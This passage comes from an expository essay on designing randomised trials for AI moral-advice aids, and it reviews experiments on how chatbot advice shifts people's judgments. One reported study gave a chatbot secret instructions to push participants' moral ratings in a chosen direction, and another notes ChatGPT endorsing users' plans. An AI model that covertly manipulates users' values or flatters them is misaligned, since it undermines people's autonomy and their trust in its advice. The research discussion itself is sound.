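| 75.6% said they had followed the advice | The chatbot changed what three-quarters of its users did | 59.5% said they had followed advice too |
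| People who followed the advice had better well-being at follow-up than people who did not | Following the advice made people feel better | The same pattern, if anything stronger |
| About 6–8% developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety | The advice harmed roughly one person in fourteen | A similar share |

The difference in advice-following was about 16 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 10 to 22. So the personal conversations probably did influence people more, though by much less than the 76% suggests. They produced no extra gain in well-being at follow-up, when the difference on a combined score was −0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04.

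Both groups talked to GPT-4o, so the trial could not show whether talking to it is better than using no chatbot. The hobby chats also contained advice, about 0.4 pieces per exchange.

For the dementia trial, the best main comparator is probably a booklet with the same facts about home help, costs and care homes. If the comparison group got nothing, the aid could succeed just by telling families that home help exists, which a booklet could do more cheaply. But most families don't get a good booklet now, so the trial might understate how much the aid would improve on what they have.

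A human adviser would be a natural comparator, but human advisers vary widely. In the donation experiment, the human advisers were other participants recruited online, who wrote an average of 65 words per conversation, while the chatbot wrote 525. A comparison with an experienced dementia nurse could give a very different result.

### One main outcome, chosen in advance

If researchers measure many outcomes, some will look better by chance. If an aid has no effect and researchers measure ten independent outcomes, the probability that at least one passes the usual 5% test is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real outcomes are often correlated, which lowers the figure, but it usually stays well above 5%. Researchers should therefore publish their main outcome and analysis plan before they see any results. Luettgau and colleagues reduced the problem for well-being by combining ten sets of questions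 into one score.

The main outcome in the AI Security Institute's study was whether people said they had followed the advice. This is like asking patients in a drug trial whether they took the tablets. Whether people take up the advice matters, but it doesn't show whether the advice helped them. Luettgau and colleagues also acknowledge that people may misremember what they did or give the answer they think the researchers want.

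For the families, the main outcome could be whether a false belief about the options led them to a mistaken decision. Three months after the decision, an interviewer would correct any such belief and ask whether the family would have decided differently. A panel would then judge whether the error was serious enough to have changed the decision.

### Judges who do not know who used the aid

Three specialists graded the X-rays in the streptomycin trial without knowing which patients had taken the drug. The panel in the dementia trial should likewise not know which families used the chatbot, but those families may repeat its phrases, which a judge could recognise. The interviewer should therefore put each family's beliefs and reasons into a standard form, without knowing which group the family was in. At the end, the researchers can ask the judges to guess each family's group. If the groups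 are equal in size and the judges guess right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

Families will know whether they used a chatbot, and participants may not believe even an honest label. Maier and colleagues truthfully told everyone whether their adviser was a person or an AI, but only 64% of those who talked to a person believed it. The researchers repeated their main analyses on only the participants who believed the label and got nearly the same results. That is reassuring, but excluding the other participants weakens the protection of random assignment.

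Judges must also agree. When licensed clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors rated how harmful pieces of advice were for the AI Security Institute, their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.35 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Luettgau and colleagues dropped the least consistent raters and the examples on which the rest disagreed. This was reasonable for training a filter, but researchers running a trial cannot drop families because the judges disagree about their decisions. Judges should agree more easily on narrow questions of fact, such as whether the father qualified for home help.

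### How long to follow people

People who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse immediately after the conversation than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared two to three weeks later. If the trial had ended on the first day, the advice would have looked mildly harmful.

The streptomycin trial could have overstated the drug's benefit if it had stopped early. Patients on streptomycin often improved at first and then got worse as their bacteria became resistant, especially after the fourth month. Crofton reports that in the second six months, another 8 patients died in the streptomycin group and another 9 in the other group. These were 16% and 24% of the patients still alive at the start of that period, a much smaller gap than in the first six months.

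After using an aid, a daughter may feel unsettled at first because the conversation made her take her father's objections to a care home seriously, or she may feel relieved for a month and then discover what the home costs. Researchers should interview families at three months, when some decisions are still reversible, and again at a year.

### How many people the trial needs

Suppose 30% of families given the booklet make a decision that the panel later judges mistaken, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 25%. They accept a 5% risk of seeing an effect when there is none. They also want 80% *power*, which means that if the fall is real, 80 out of 100 such trials would detect it. The number of people needed in each arm is

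n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of mistaken decisions. The figure 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. Here,

n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,250.

With one decision-maker per family, the trial needs about 2,500 families. The sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so halving the effect roughly quadruples the size of the trial. Other problems also quickly increase the number of families needed. Each row below changes one thing about the basic trial.

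| Change to the basic trial | People per arm |
|---|---|
| None | 1,250 |
| The aid cuts mistaken decisions from 30% to 20% | 290 |
| A fifth of the families drop out | 1,560 |
| A fifth of the booklet group get the same benefit from a chatbot of their own | 1,930 |
| Judges miss a fifth of real mistakes and wrongly flag a tenth of sound decisions | 2,650 |

The last row shows why training the judges is worthwhile. Their errors would shrink the measured difference from 5 points to 3.5, so the trial would need more than twice as many people.

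Small trials can also seem to show that an aid has no effect when they can't rule out a large one. In the donation experiment, which had about 150 people per condition, those who consulted the chatbot gave £25.80 on average, and those without advice gave £30.40. The difference was not statistically significant, and the paper's title states that neither kind of advice changed behaviour. But the published averages and their margins of error imply a 95% interval for the difference from about £10 less with the chatbot to £1 more. A £10 fall would be about a third of the average donation without advice.

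The AI Security Institute's trial was much larger, though Luettgau and colleagues based its size on similar studies rather than a formal calculation. They divided people evenly among nine groups, so only about 256 were in the hobby group. This made the interval for the comparison between personal advice and hobbies about 60% wider than it would have been with half the participants on each side.

### Telling deference from reasoning

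If the aid reduces mistakes, the daughter may have understood its reasons or simply followed its recommendation. The main outcome does not show which happened, and the two have different consequences if the aid is wrong or unavailable.

A trial can vary the reasons while keeping the recommendation the same. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave people advice on everyday dilemmas with good reasons, absurd reasons or none. If people weigh the reasons, good ones should persuade them more than a bare recommendation does. Advice with good reasons was not detectably more persuasive than advice with none, though absurd reasons may have made advice less persuasive. In another of their experiments, everyone read advice written by an AI, but some were told that a human philosopher had written it, so any difference in persuasion would come from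 the supposed author rather than the content.

The absurd reasons are an important part of the design. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) compares advice with and without an argument, in a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, by Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), similarly compares bare answers with answers that come with a sentence or two of ethical justification. If the justified answers are more persuasive, people may have followed the argument or just been impressed that there was one. An absurd argument of the same length helps to separate these explanations.

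If advice persuades people equally well with and without an explanation, that does not prove they are deferring to it. Someone who reads "you should tell your sister" with no explanation may think of the reasons on their own.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a way to separate decisions from reasons using each participant's values. Each person saw three chatbots respond to eight everyday dilemmas. One matched the person's values in both its decisions and its reasons, one only in its decisions, and one only in its reasons. People then chose which they would rather ask, and which they would allow to draft a message or act for them. Because everyone saw all three, differences between people could not distort the comparison. However, the design measures which adviser people prefer, and they might prefer one that does not improve their thinking.

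Researchers could also test how people reason after they stop using the aid. Suppose it recommended that a daughter keep her father at home because a carer could stay overnight. An interviewer could later ask her what she would do if no night carer were available. If she understood the reason for the recommendation, she should at least reconsider. The interviewer could then ask her to work alone through a new case, such as whether to stop a relative with dementia from driving.

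| Test | If people weigh the reasons | If people defer |
|---|---|---|
| Good reasons or none | Good reasons persuade more | No difference |
| Good reasons or absurd ones | Good reasons persuade more | No difference |
| The fact behind the advice changes | They reconsider | They repeat the advice |
| A new case without the aid | They may do better than the booklet group | They do no better, or worse |

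Most people will probably do some of each, so researchers should measure how far the results lean toward one or the other. They should also use absurd reasons only in invented cases, because it would be wrong to give a family bad arguments about where a real parent should live.

### When participants influence one another

If the daughter uses the aid and her brother gets the booklet, they will talk, and the trial will compare two people who both benefited somewhat from the aid. Researchers can solve this by assigning whole families to the same group. Carers' support groups are more difficult, because twenty carers who meet every week may share everything the chatbot told them.

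The usual remedy is to randomise whole groups. *Cognitive-behavioral therapy on psychological stress and quality of life*, a trial among people with tuberculosis, randomised 20 communities, ten to the therapy and ten to usual care.

This protection is expensive. Members of a group tend to resemble each other, so twenty carers from one group provide less information than twenty unconnected carers. The *intra-group correlation*, written ρ, is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between groups. For groups of m people, the trial must be larger by a factor of

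1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 20 people per support group and a within-group correlation of only 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so each arm needs about 2,440 people (122 groups) instead of 1,250.

Finding out how much people share is therefore worthwhile before choosing to randomise groups. If a fifth of the booklet group would pick up the aid's full benefit from others, a trial that randomises individuals would still need only about 1,930 people per arm. Randomising groups of this size requires fewer people only once that proportion reaches roughly three in ten. But sharing also makes the aid look less effective than it is, and adding participants does not correct that. Researchers may still prefer to randomise groups if the size of the effect matters to them as much as whether there is one.

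Randomising groups can also undo the concealment that the envelopes provided, because once a support group has its assignment, the person inviting carers knows what each of them will receive. The best protection is to enrol every carer before assigning the groups.

### When the model changes before the trial ends

A trial with a year of follow-up would almost certainly report on a model that most people no longer used. The AI Security Institute finished recruiting for its study in early July 2025 and began its last follow-ups at the end of that month. In August, OpenAI released GPT-5 and made it the default model in ChatGPT.

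Researchers can at least keep the aid constant during the trial. They can use a single dated version, as Luettgau and colleagues did, or run a model with downloadable weights on their own computers, so that no company can withdraw it. The result will then be clear, but may still be out of date.

The MRC faced a similar problem when resistance made streptomycin alone inadequate. It ran a second trial that added another drug, and resistance appeared in 70% of cases on streptomycin alone and in at most 9% on the combination. It then ran a third trial to find the best dose. Kerantzas and Jacobs point out that all three trials had the same design, so researchers could compare and combine their results.

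Researchers could plan from the start to add each important new model to the trial as another arm, keeping the same entry rules, booklet and outcomes. This design is called a platform trial. Its main rule is to compare families given a new model only with families who joined the booklet group during the same period. Families who joined two years earlier may have had worse chatbots at home or different care services, and researchers could mistake the effects of those differences for effects of the new model.

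A trial would also be more useful to the next developer if it tested a design choice that outlasts a particular model, rather than producing a precise result about one version of GPT-4o. For example, researchers could assign some families to an aid that asks questions and others to one that makes recommendations, and use several models for each to see whether the difference between the two approaches holds across models.

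### Consent to a study that may change people's values

Patients in the streptomycin trial were not told they were in a trial. The doctors justified withholding the drug partly by its short supply. Patients assigned to bed rest had priority for hospital beds and were to receive streptomycin later if it worked and supplies improved. No ethics committee today would accept the secrecy, and scarcity cannot justify withholding a chatbot. But researchers do not know whether the aid is better than a good booklet, so it is fair to assign people to one or the other at random.

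Consent is harder when the aid may change what people care about. The daughter's later approval may partly reflect the aid's influence on her values, and if she objects, the researchers cannot restore her old values.

Experiments that deceive participants often rely on a full explanation afterwards. Venerina and colleagues put some participants on a video call with six people who secretly followed a script, and played others recorded answers that supposedly came from an AI. In most of the dilemmas, the answers went against what people normally think is right. The researchers told everyone the truth at the end. That may be enough when someone has only formed a view about an imaginary runaway trolley, but it is hardly enough when a woman has already acted on her view and moved her father.

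The best remedy is to be open with participants before the conversation begins. Luettgau and colleagues told participants that the advice came from an AI and that they should treat it with caution, and gave them details of mental health support. Researchers in the dementia trial should also tell participants that these conversations sometimes change what people think matters, and describe the direction if earlier studies have found one. They could also show the daughter the values she recorded at the start and ask whether she endorses the change, before asking again for permission to use her data. She could then notice a change she had not chosen, though this would not undo it. The reminder might affect her decision, so the booklet group should get it too.

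Some trial designs assign people to groups first and seek consent only from those who will receive the new treatment. Such a design would keep the booklet group from hearing about the aid and looking for a chatbot of their own. It would also mean studying that group's moral decisions without telling them, which seems a bad way to test something meant to help people decide for themselves.

The father cannot give informed consent, though he has more at stake than anyone. His daughter would normally speak for him, but the trial is testing her decision. Someone independent should therefore be able to object on his behalf, and researchers should ask him how he is and stop if their visits distress him. Researchers also need a plan in case they find at the three-month interview that he could have stayed at home. The daughter should hear this from someone who can help her bring him back if she wants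 to.

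## What experiments with AI moral advice have shown

The experiments published so far are much simpler than the dementia trial. In most of them, researchers give people an invented dilemma, show them advice and record whether their answers change. The answers often change, but few of the experiments can show whether the new answers are better.

### Contradictory advice from the first ChatGPT

In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl repeatedly asked it whether sacrificing one person to save five would be right. They varied the wording and received some answers in favor of the sacrifice and some against it. For *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023), they kept three answers on each side. A week later they recruited 1,851 Americans to judge a trolley problem after reading one of the answers. In the "switch" version,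 someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the "bridge" version, someone has to push a large stranger in front of the trolley to stop it.

In both versions, people who read an argument for the sacrifice found it more acceptable than people who read an argument against it. In the bridge version, most people agreed with whichever argument they had read. Whether the advice was labelled as coming from ChatGPT or from a moral adviser made almost no difference. Afterwards, 80% of people said they would have given the same answer without the advice, but the answers they thought they would have given still depended on which advice they had read.

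The experiment had no group without advice, so it cannot show how far either argument moved people from their own views. The researchers analysed only the 767 people (41%) who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. They had announced this rule in advance, but people who remember advice may be the ones it influenced most, so the effect on everyone else could have been smaller.

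The use of contradictory advice is still a strength that most later experiments lack. Whatever the right answer to the trolley problem is, some people read an argument against it, and that argument was persuasive too, so people were not simply recognising the better case. Krügel and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT threatened to corrupt moral judgment. A model that gives the same answer however people word the question would not give contradictory advice, though it could be wrong every time.

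*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) extended the work in two studies with 1,925 people. ChatGPT's advice again had about as much influence as an expert's, but not on every decision. Decisions based on negative emotions were harder to change.

### Trust and reasons

People do not need to trust an adviser much to follow its advice. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), which covers 6,896 people in 12 countries, participants generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones but still moved their judgments towards the AI's advice. They moved further when the advice was deontological (based on moral rules) than when it was utilitarian (based on the best overall result).

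Landes, Francis and Everett found the same gap between trust and influence with everyday dilemmas. People rated human advisers as more trustworthy, but AI advice persuaded them just as much. In a second experiment, participants talked to a real language model, and how much it persuaded them did not depend on its past performance or on how trustworthy they thought it was. This seems their most worrying result, because a track record is one of the few good reasons to trust a moral adviser.

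In the third experiment by Landes and colleagues, described earlier, good reasons persuaded people no more than a recommendation without reasons, and absurd reasons may have persuaded them less. Landes and colleagues suggest that people check whether each piece of advice seems good enough, without weighing the argument for it. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* reports a similar result but suggests instead that moral dilemmas are a burden and people may welcome any advice that relieves them of it.

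By contrast, in an experiment by Venerina and colleagues, participants went along with a supposed AI's answers considerably more when it added a brief justification, such as an appeal to minimising harm. The answers went against normal moral views. With a justification, the AI influenced participants about as much as six people who all gave the same answer.

The two findings may be compatible. People may accept a recommendation without reasons if it already sounds sensible, as it probably did in many of Landes and colleagues' everyday dilemmas, but want a reason if it sounds wrong. A short reference to a principle may then be enough to persuade them. If so, explanations would be most persuasive when the advice is bad, which is the opposite of what people who want AI systems to explain their advice hope for. Nobody has tested this directly.

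### Whether the change lasts

Most of these experiments ended within minutes, so participants may have gone along with the advice only temporarily. Two studies from 2026 asked their participants again two weeks later.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate eight situations from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promoted a relative who does poor work. After each rating, the participant talked for five minutes to a chatbot running on Doubao, a Chinese model. For four of the situations, the chatbot had secret instructions to make the participant's judgment more lenient if the rating was above 5 and stricter if it was below. For the other four, it chatted about subjects such as whether dogs are better than cats.

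| Average rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Chat about something else (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Ratings just after the chat and two weeks later did not differ significantly, although Teng and colleagues describe the effect as strengthening over that period.

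Regression to the mean is a further problem for the follow-up. People who give an unusually high rating tend to give a lower one next time, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. The chatbot argued for leniency only when the rating was high, so some of the later fall would have happened anyway. In the supplement, the researchers separate out the situations that people had rated above 5 but had not discussed. These ratings barely moved during the five-minute chat, so the immediate effect looks real. But they fell over the next two weeks while the ratings of the discussed situations held steady, so the gap narrowed. Some of the effect may have lasted, but probably less than the table suggests.

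The chatbot pushed the same people towards strictness on some questions and leniency on others, depending only on their initial views. The researchers did not have to believe that either change was an improvement, and the ratings cannot show that either was.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, gave GPT-4o either a deontological or a utilitarian outlook. In their first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed all 20 with one of the two models and judged them again, and two weeks after that they judged them once more on their own. Each model moved people towards its own outlook. Straight after the discussions, the two groups were 0.90 standard deviations apart on the deontological score and 0.98 on the utilitarian one. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. The researchers call this slight decay, although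 the deontological gap had shrunk by about two-fifths.

The scores come from a method called process dissociation. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act does more good than harm, so a strict rule against harming people conflicts with the best overall result. In the other ten, a similar act achieves too little to justify it, and both outlooks reject it. Let i be the share of harmful acts that a person rejects when the outlooks conflict, and c the share when they agree. The utilitarian score U and the deontological score D are

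U = c − i and D = i ÷ (1 − U).

Suppose someone rejects 8 of the 10 acts that both outlooks condemn and 5 of the 10 on which they conflict. Their utilitarian score is then U = 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. It could rise to 0.5 because they now reject all ten acts that both outlooks condemn, which almost everyone would call an improvement, or because they now accept two more sacrifices on which the outlooks disagree. The score alone doesn't show which change occurred. Reporting the ten agreed cases separately would give a trial at least a rough measure of whether people were judging better.

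Participants saw the same 20 dilemmas three times, so they may have remembered their answers and wanted to be consistent. The study therefore provides little evidence of how they would handle a problem they had never discussed.

In a second study with 274 people, the researchers added a group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot and then asked everyone about 11 new policies, including mandatory vaccination, legal euthanasia and gun restrictions. They report that the deontological model indirectly reduced people's willingness to vote for all 11 by making them more deontological. This indirect effect combines an estimate of how much the chatbot raised the deontological score with an estimate of how closely that score was associated with opposing the policy. The researchers randomized which model people talked to but not their deontological scores, so the second estimate is only a correlation.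 The evidence that the chatbot affected willingness to vote for the policies is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it affected judgments of the dilemmas.

### Arguing against someone's first answer

The pharmacist and the daughter already had some idea of what to do when they opened a chatbot. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the AI disagrees with a person's initial judgment. In Kobe, 56 adults aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83 judged both trolley problems on a six-point scale. Each then watched a recording of ChatGPT writing an argument against their answer, read the argument aloud and judged again.

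About a third of people changed sides. In the switch version, 23% of the younger adults and 39% of the older ones did, and in the bridge version, 32% and 41% did. The age difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08), although older people's ratings did move significantly further than younger people's in the switch version.

These figures are hard to interpret because there was no control group that reconsidered their answers without reading a counterargument. Some people would have changed sides just from being asked twice, especially since the scale had no midpoint and a single step from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate" counted as a reversal.

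The differences between people are more informative. In both versions, people who found the decision difficult were more likely to reverse their first answer, and in the switch version so were people who were less confident in it. That is roughly how a sensible person uses a second opinion. But in the bridge version, older adults who reversed their answer scored lower on nine of ten cognitive tests than those who didn't, which suggests that some of them found the argument hard to answer and gave in. General trust in AI did not predict who would reverse their answer, which is consistent with the earlier findings on trust.

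In the last of the four studies in Wolff's *What Should (A)I Do?* (2026), people also decided before they received advice. They often abandoned their first decision when the advice opposed it, and were more likely to do so if they found the advice helpful. It made no difference whether the adviser was a person or an AI. In another of the studies, people received advice from both at once. When the two conflicted, people's decisions depended on what the advice recommended and how helpful it seemed, and they did not consistently side with either adviser.

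### Aids meant to help people deliberate

The advisers discussed so far were meant to change people's answers, or at least to supply one. Other systems are meant to help people think or reach agreement, so their success should be easier to recognise.

*Beyond argumentation*, a Stanford working paper, describes two experiments with about 5,000 participants in total. An AI held a Socratic dialogue with people about disputed American policies, prompting them to set out the arguments for their position. In the first experiment, other participants wrote reflectively, used an AI that helped them regulate their emotions, or used one that corrected their grammar. The grammar group is a useful comparison because they also wrote about the issue with an AI's help, but the AI did not question their reasoning.

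The dialogue moved people with extreme views on gun regulation towards the middle. In the second experiment, on abortion, handguns and voter identification, participants with extreme views again became more moderate, gave more to causes across the party divide and endorsed fewer extreme comments. Analysis of the transcripts suggests that they considered more alternative perspectives but did not argue any better. Only part of the change remained after a month, and it hardly spread to issues that people had not discussed, so the dialogue probably did not teach a general way of thinking.

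Less extreme positions are a poor measure of better moral judgment, though they may make compromise easier, which is a reasonable goal for a political forum. An American in 1850 who wanted to abolish slavery immediately held an extreme view, and a conversation that made that person more moderate would have done harm. The finding that people considered more perspectives is better evidence of improvement, since nearly everyone agrees that overlooking what the other side would say is a fault.

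The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025) reports that the platform has also launched outside the laboratory, in Washington, where a team member described it as "very much in the building stage".

In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator for groups, in *Science*. It drafts many possible group statements from the members' written opinions, predicts how each member would rank them, and uses a simulated election to choose a winner. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

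In experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. They rated the statements as clearer, more informative and less biased, and the groups' views tended to converge. The researchers found the same results in a virtual citizens' assembly representative of the British population. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later analysis, sets out the steps still needed before public bodies could use such a system for real decisions. *Beyond Moderation* tests a similar process, in which people vote on AI-written consensus statements between rounds of discussion.

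Critics writing in Communications of the ACM object that people who never talk to each other are not deliberating, and that a system built to maximise agreement neglects the conflict that democracy needs. Participants are asked for criticism, and the machine's successful statements included minority views, so the objection may be too strong. But as with consensus in ethics consultation, agreement is no sign that the group is right.

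Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, came closer to measuring reasoning. They put 217 students into groups of three to decide whether a self-driving car should protect its passengers, protect pedestrians or treat everyone equally. Some groups were all students, while in others GPT-5 secretly took the third place as either a supportive colleague or a contrarian.

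The researchers counted how often the students made claims that included both a reason and a limit. The pharmacist might say, "I should speak to my colleague first, because there may be an explanation, unless patients are already at risk." Students made more of these claims with the supportive AI than in the all-human groups. The contrarian AI slightly broadened the range of moral concerns students raised. Neither AI had much effect on the final decisions, which depended mainly on the students' initial views.

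A claim with a reason and a limit is usually better than a bare assertion, so this is some evidence of improvement. However, Jin and colleagues measured the improvement while the AI was in the discussion, and the justifications students wrote afterwards improved only slightly. A student can also give a careful, qualified argument for a bad conclusion.

### Real decisions and later performance

The best evidence on real decisions comes from studies already described. In the UK AI Security Institute's trial, advice about personal problems changed what people said they did but did not improve their well-being. In Maier and colleagues' donation experiment, people rated ChatGPT-5.5 more than 0.9 standard deviations higher than the human advisers on both rationality and trustworthiness, but donations did not clearly differ between the groups.

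The content of the advice may explain this. ChatGPT named an amount in 64% of conversations and the human advisers in 33%, but they suggested almost the same sum on average. ChatGPT also endorsed users' plans more often than the human advisers did, and an adviser that endorses people's plans is unlikely to change those plans. In any case, the experiment could not have shown that advice improved people's decisions, because nobody knows how much of £97 a person ought to give away.

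Teachers have begun to use AI in ethics classes, which might provide evidence of lasting skill. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) reports that participants' scores on a survey of ethical awareness rose by 1.4 standard deviations after group discussions with AI agents. Before-and-after scores like these don't show how much of the gain came from the agents and how much from spending time on ethics. In *Integrating large language models into medical undergraduate laboratory course*, students chose whether to use a language model, so those who used one may have differed from the start from those who didn't.

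There appears to be no published trial in which people use an aid, lose access to it and are later tested on how well they reason about a new moral problem on their own. The two-week follow-up by Lyu and colleagues is the closest, but it repeated the same dilemmas and measured which way people leaned. This gap is serious because the main hope for these aids and one of the main fears, moral deskilling, both concern what people can do without them.

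The table below compares the main studies. The last column gives the outcome each study measured, since even a well-designed study cannot show an improvement that the researchers did not measure.

| Study | Comparator | Outcome | Longest follow-up | Could the outcome tell a better judgment from a different one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krügel and colleagues | The opposite advice | Judgment on a trolley problem | None | Partly: both sides' advice persuaded people, so they were not just recognising the better case |
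| Landes and colleagues | A human adviser; good, absurd or no reasons | Change in judgment | None reported | Partly: absurd reasons should not persuade |
| *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* | Human advisers | Trust and change in judgment | None reported | No |
| Teng and colleagues | A chat about something else | Rating of immorality | 14–16 days | No |
| Lyu and colleagues | A model with the opposite outlook; no chatbot in the second study | Deontological and utilitarian scores | 2 weeks | No, though half the dilemmas have an answer both outlooks accept |
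| Tamura and colleagues | None | Changing sides | None | No |
| *Beyond argumentation* | Reflective writing and other AI help | Less extreme positions | 1 month | No |
| Habermas Machine | Human mediators | Preferred statement and agreement | None reported | No |
| Jin and colleagues | All-human groups | Claims with reasons and limits | None | Partly: it assessed the form of an argument, not whether it was sound |
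| Maier and colleagues | A human adviser or no advice | Donation | None | No |

### Whether people defer too readily

One reading of these results is that people defer far too easily to advice on moral questions. They follow contradictory advice, take little notice of an adviser's record or reasons, and believe they would have reached the same answer alone. If the pharmacist does the same, the decision about the colleague will depend on what the chatbot happens to say.

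The other reading is that people treat advice as a second opinion and give it moderate weight, which is sensible when a question is hard. Most of the people in Kobe kept their original answer, and the less certain ones were more likely to change. Absurd reasons may put people off. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, people chose among three chatbots, and 40% of their choices went to the one that reasoned from their own values but recommended the opposite decision. This suggests many people want an adviser who shares their values but will challenge their decisions. They were also wary of handing over control, since the share of choices that rejected all three chatbots rose from 12% when the task was to consult one to 38% when it was to let one act for them. But the study measured which adviser people preferred, and someone who chooses an adviser carefully can still follow its advice without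 question.

The participants in the 2022 experiment were not necessarily unreasonable either. Each saw a single answer and could not have known that ChatGPT would have argued the other side if the wording had been different. The participants in Landes and colleagues' second experiment had less excuse, because they had evidence of how the model had performed and that evidence made no difference.

Some simple arithmetic helps to show what the two readings disagree about. Take a question with two possible answers, one of which is right. Let p be the share of people who would get it right alone, and q the share of the time that the advice is right. Let a be the share of people with the wrong answer who switch when the advice is right, and b the share with the right answer who switch when the advice is wrong. If the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to the users' mistakes, advice changes the share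 of people who are right by

q(1 − p)a − (1 − q)pb.

The first part is the people good advice corrects, and the second is the people bad advice misleads. In the invented examples below, 70% of people would be right without advice.

| Advice is right | Switch after good advice | Switch after bad advice | People who end up right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 35% | 35% | 63% |
| 90% of the time | 35% | 35% | 77% |
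| 50% of the time | 35% | 10% | 72% |

In the first two rows, people cannot tell good advice from bad, so a equals b and the formula reduces to a(q − p). Advice then helps people if the adviser is right more often than they are and harms them if it is right less often. In the third row, people benefit even from an adviser that is right only half the time, because they reject most of its mistakes.

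The experiments suggest that people are closer to the first two rows than to the third. They may reject nonsense, but there is little evidence that they can tell good advice from plausible bad advice. Whether their deference does harm would then depend mostly on how good the advice is. In December 2022, ChatGPT gave bad advice on the trolley problem, since its answer varied with the wording. Current models are far more capable, so the same deference could now do more good than harm on questions of fact, such as what help the father is entitled to at home.

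That defence of deference is weaker than it may seem. The pharmacist knows things about the colleague that no chatbot does, and an average success rate gives no information about cases where the user is the better judge. Errors also add up differently when many people consult the same model, because a model with a consistent moral outlook would push them all in the same direction, while contradictory advice pushes people in different directions. Lyu and colleagues found that such a push can still be detected two weeks later.

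It is also hard to measure q for moral advice. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* describes a pilot study in which people compared GPT-4's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on twenty dilemmas from his newspaper column. Comparison with an expert is a demanding test, but the pilot asked people which advice was more useful, and people with poor moral judgment may find poor advice very useful.

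Researchers could estimate a and b directly by using questions with known answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) has a suitable design. An adviser argues for the correct answer on either all four opening questions or only two, and people learn how it did before they decide whether to listen to it again. A moral version could use the factual parts of a real decision. For example, families could get advice about home care from a chatbot they had already seen make mistakes. Researchers could count how often the families accepted its true claims and how often they accepted its false ones, then correct the false ones before anyone acted on them.

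## Finding harm in trials and long follow-up

The longest follow-up in these experiments on AI advice was a month. About thirty years passed before researchers saw signs that a generous programme of personal guidance in Massachusetts had harmed the boys who received it.

### Five years of friendly guidance

Richard Clarke Cabot was a physician and professor of clinical medicine and social ethics at Harvard. According to *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022), he was appalled by a study in which 80% of the men from one Massachusetts reformatory had reoffended. He thought it would be better to reach boys before they got into trouble. In 1935 he founded the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which gave boys from poor families an adult to guide them.

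*Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial that began with 650 boys aged 5 to 13. Staff psychologists rated the boys on 142 variables, including health, aggressiveness and home life, and paired similar boys. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair got a counsellor. The counsellors visited about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. They took the boys on trips, taught them reading and arithmetic, encouraged them to go to church and summer camp, and advised their families. The other boys got no special services. Wartime shortages forced the study to shrink in 1942, but whenever a boy lost his counsellor, his match left the comparison group too, leaving 253 pairs.

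Follow-ups in 1948 and 1956 found no measurable effect on crime. Joan McCord, who had worked on the second, began a third in 1975, when most of the men were in their forties. About two-thirds of the treated men felt the project had improved their lives, and most remembered their counsellors fondly, according to NZ Skeptics' *Is Counselling Useful?* (1995).

Their records were less encouraging. *Consideration of Some Effects of a Counseling Program* (McCord, 1981) counted a man's outcome as undesirable if he had been convicted of a serious crime, had died before 35, or had been diagnosed with alcoholism, schizophrenia or manic depression. By this definition, 42% of the treated men had undesirable outcomes, compared with 32% of the others. With about 241 men in each group, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly 1 to 19 points. If the programme caused the whole difference, it harmed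 about one boy in ten. Northeastern University's *Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study*, a page by the team that now runs the project, reports that the treated men did not do better on any outcome. They were also more likely to have high blood pressure or heart trouble and to find their work unsatisfying.

Nobody knows why, but McCord suspected that the counsellors had raised the boys' hopes without giving them the means to fulfil them. Gottfredson (2010) discusses another of her explanations, that boys at the summer camps encouraged each other by boasting about what they had got away with.

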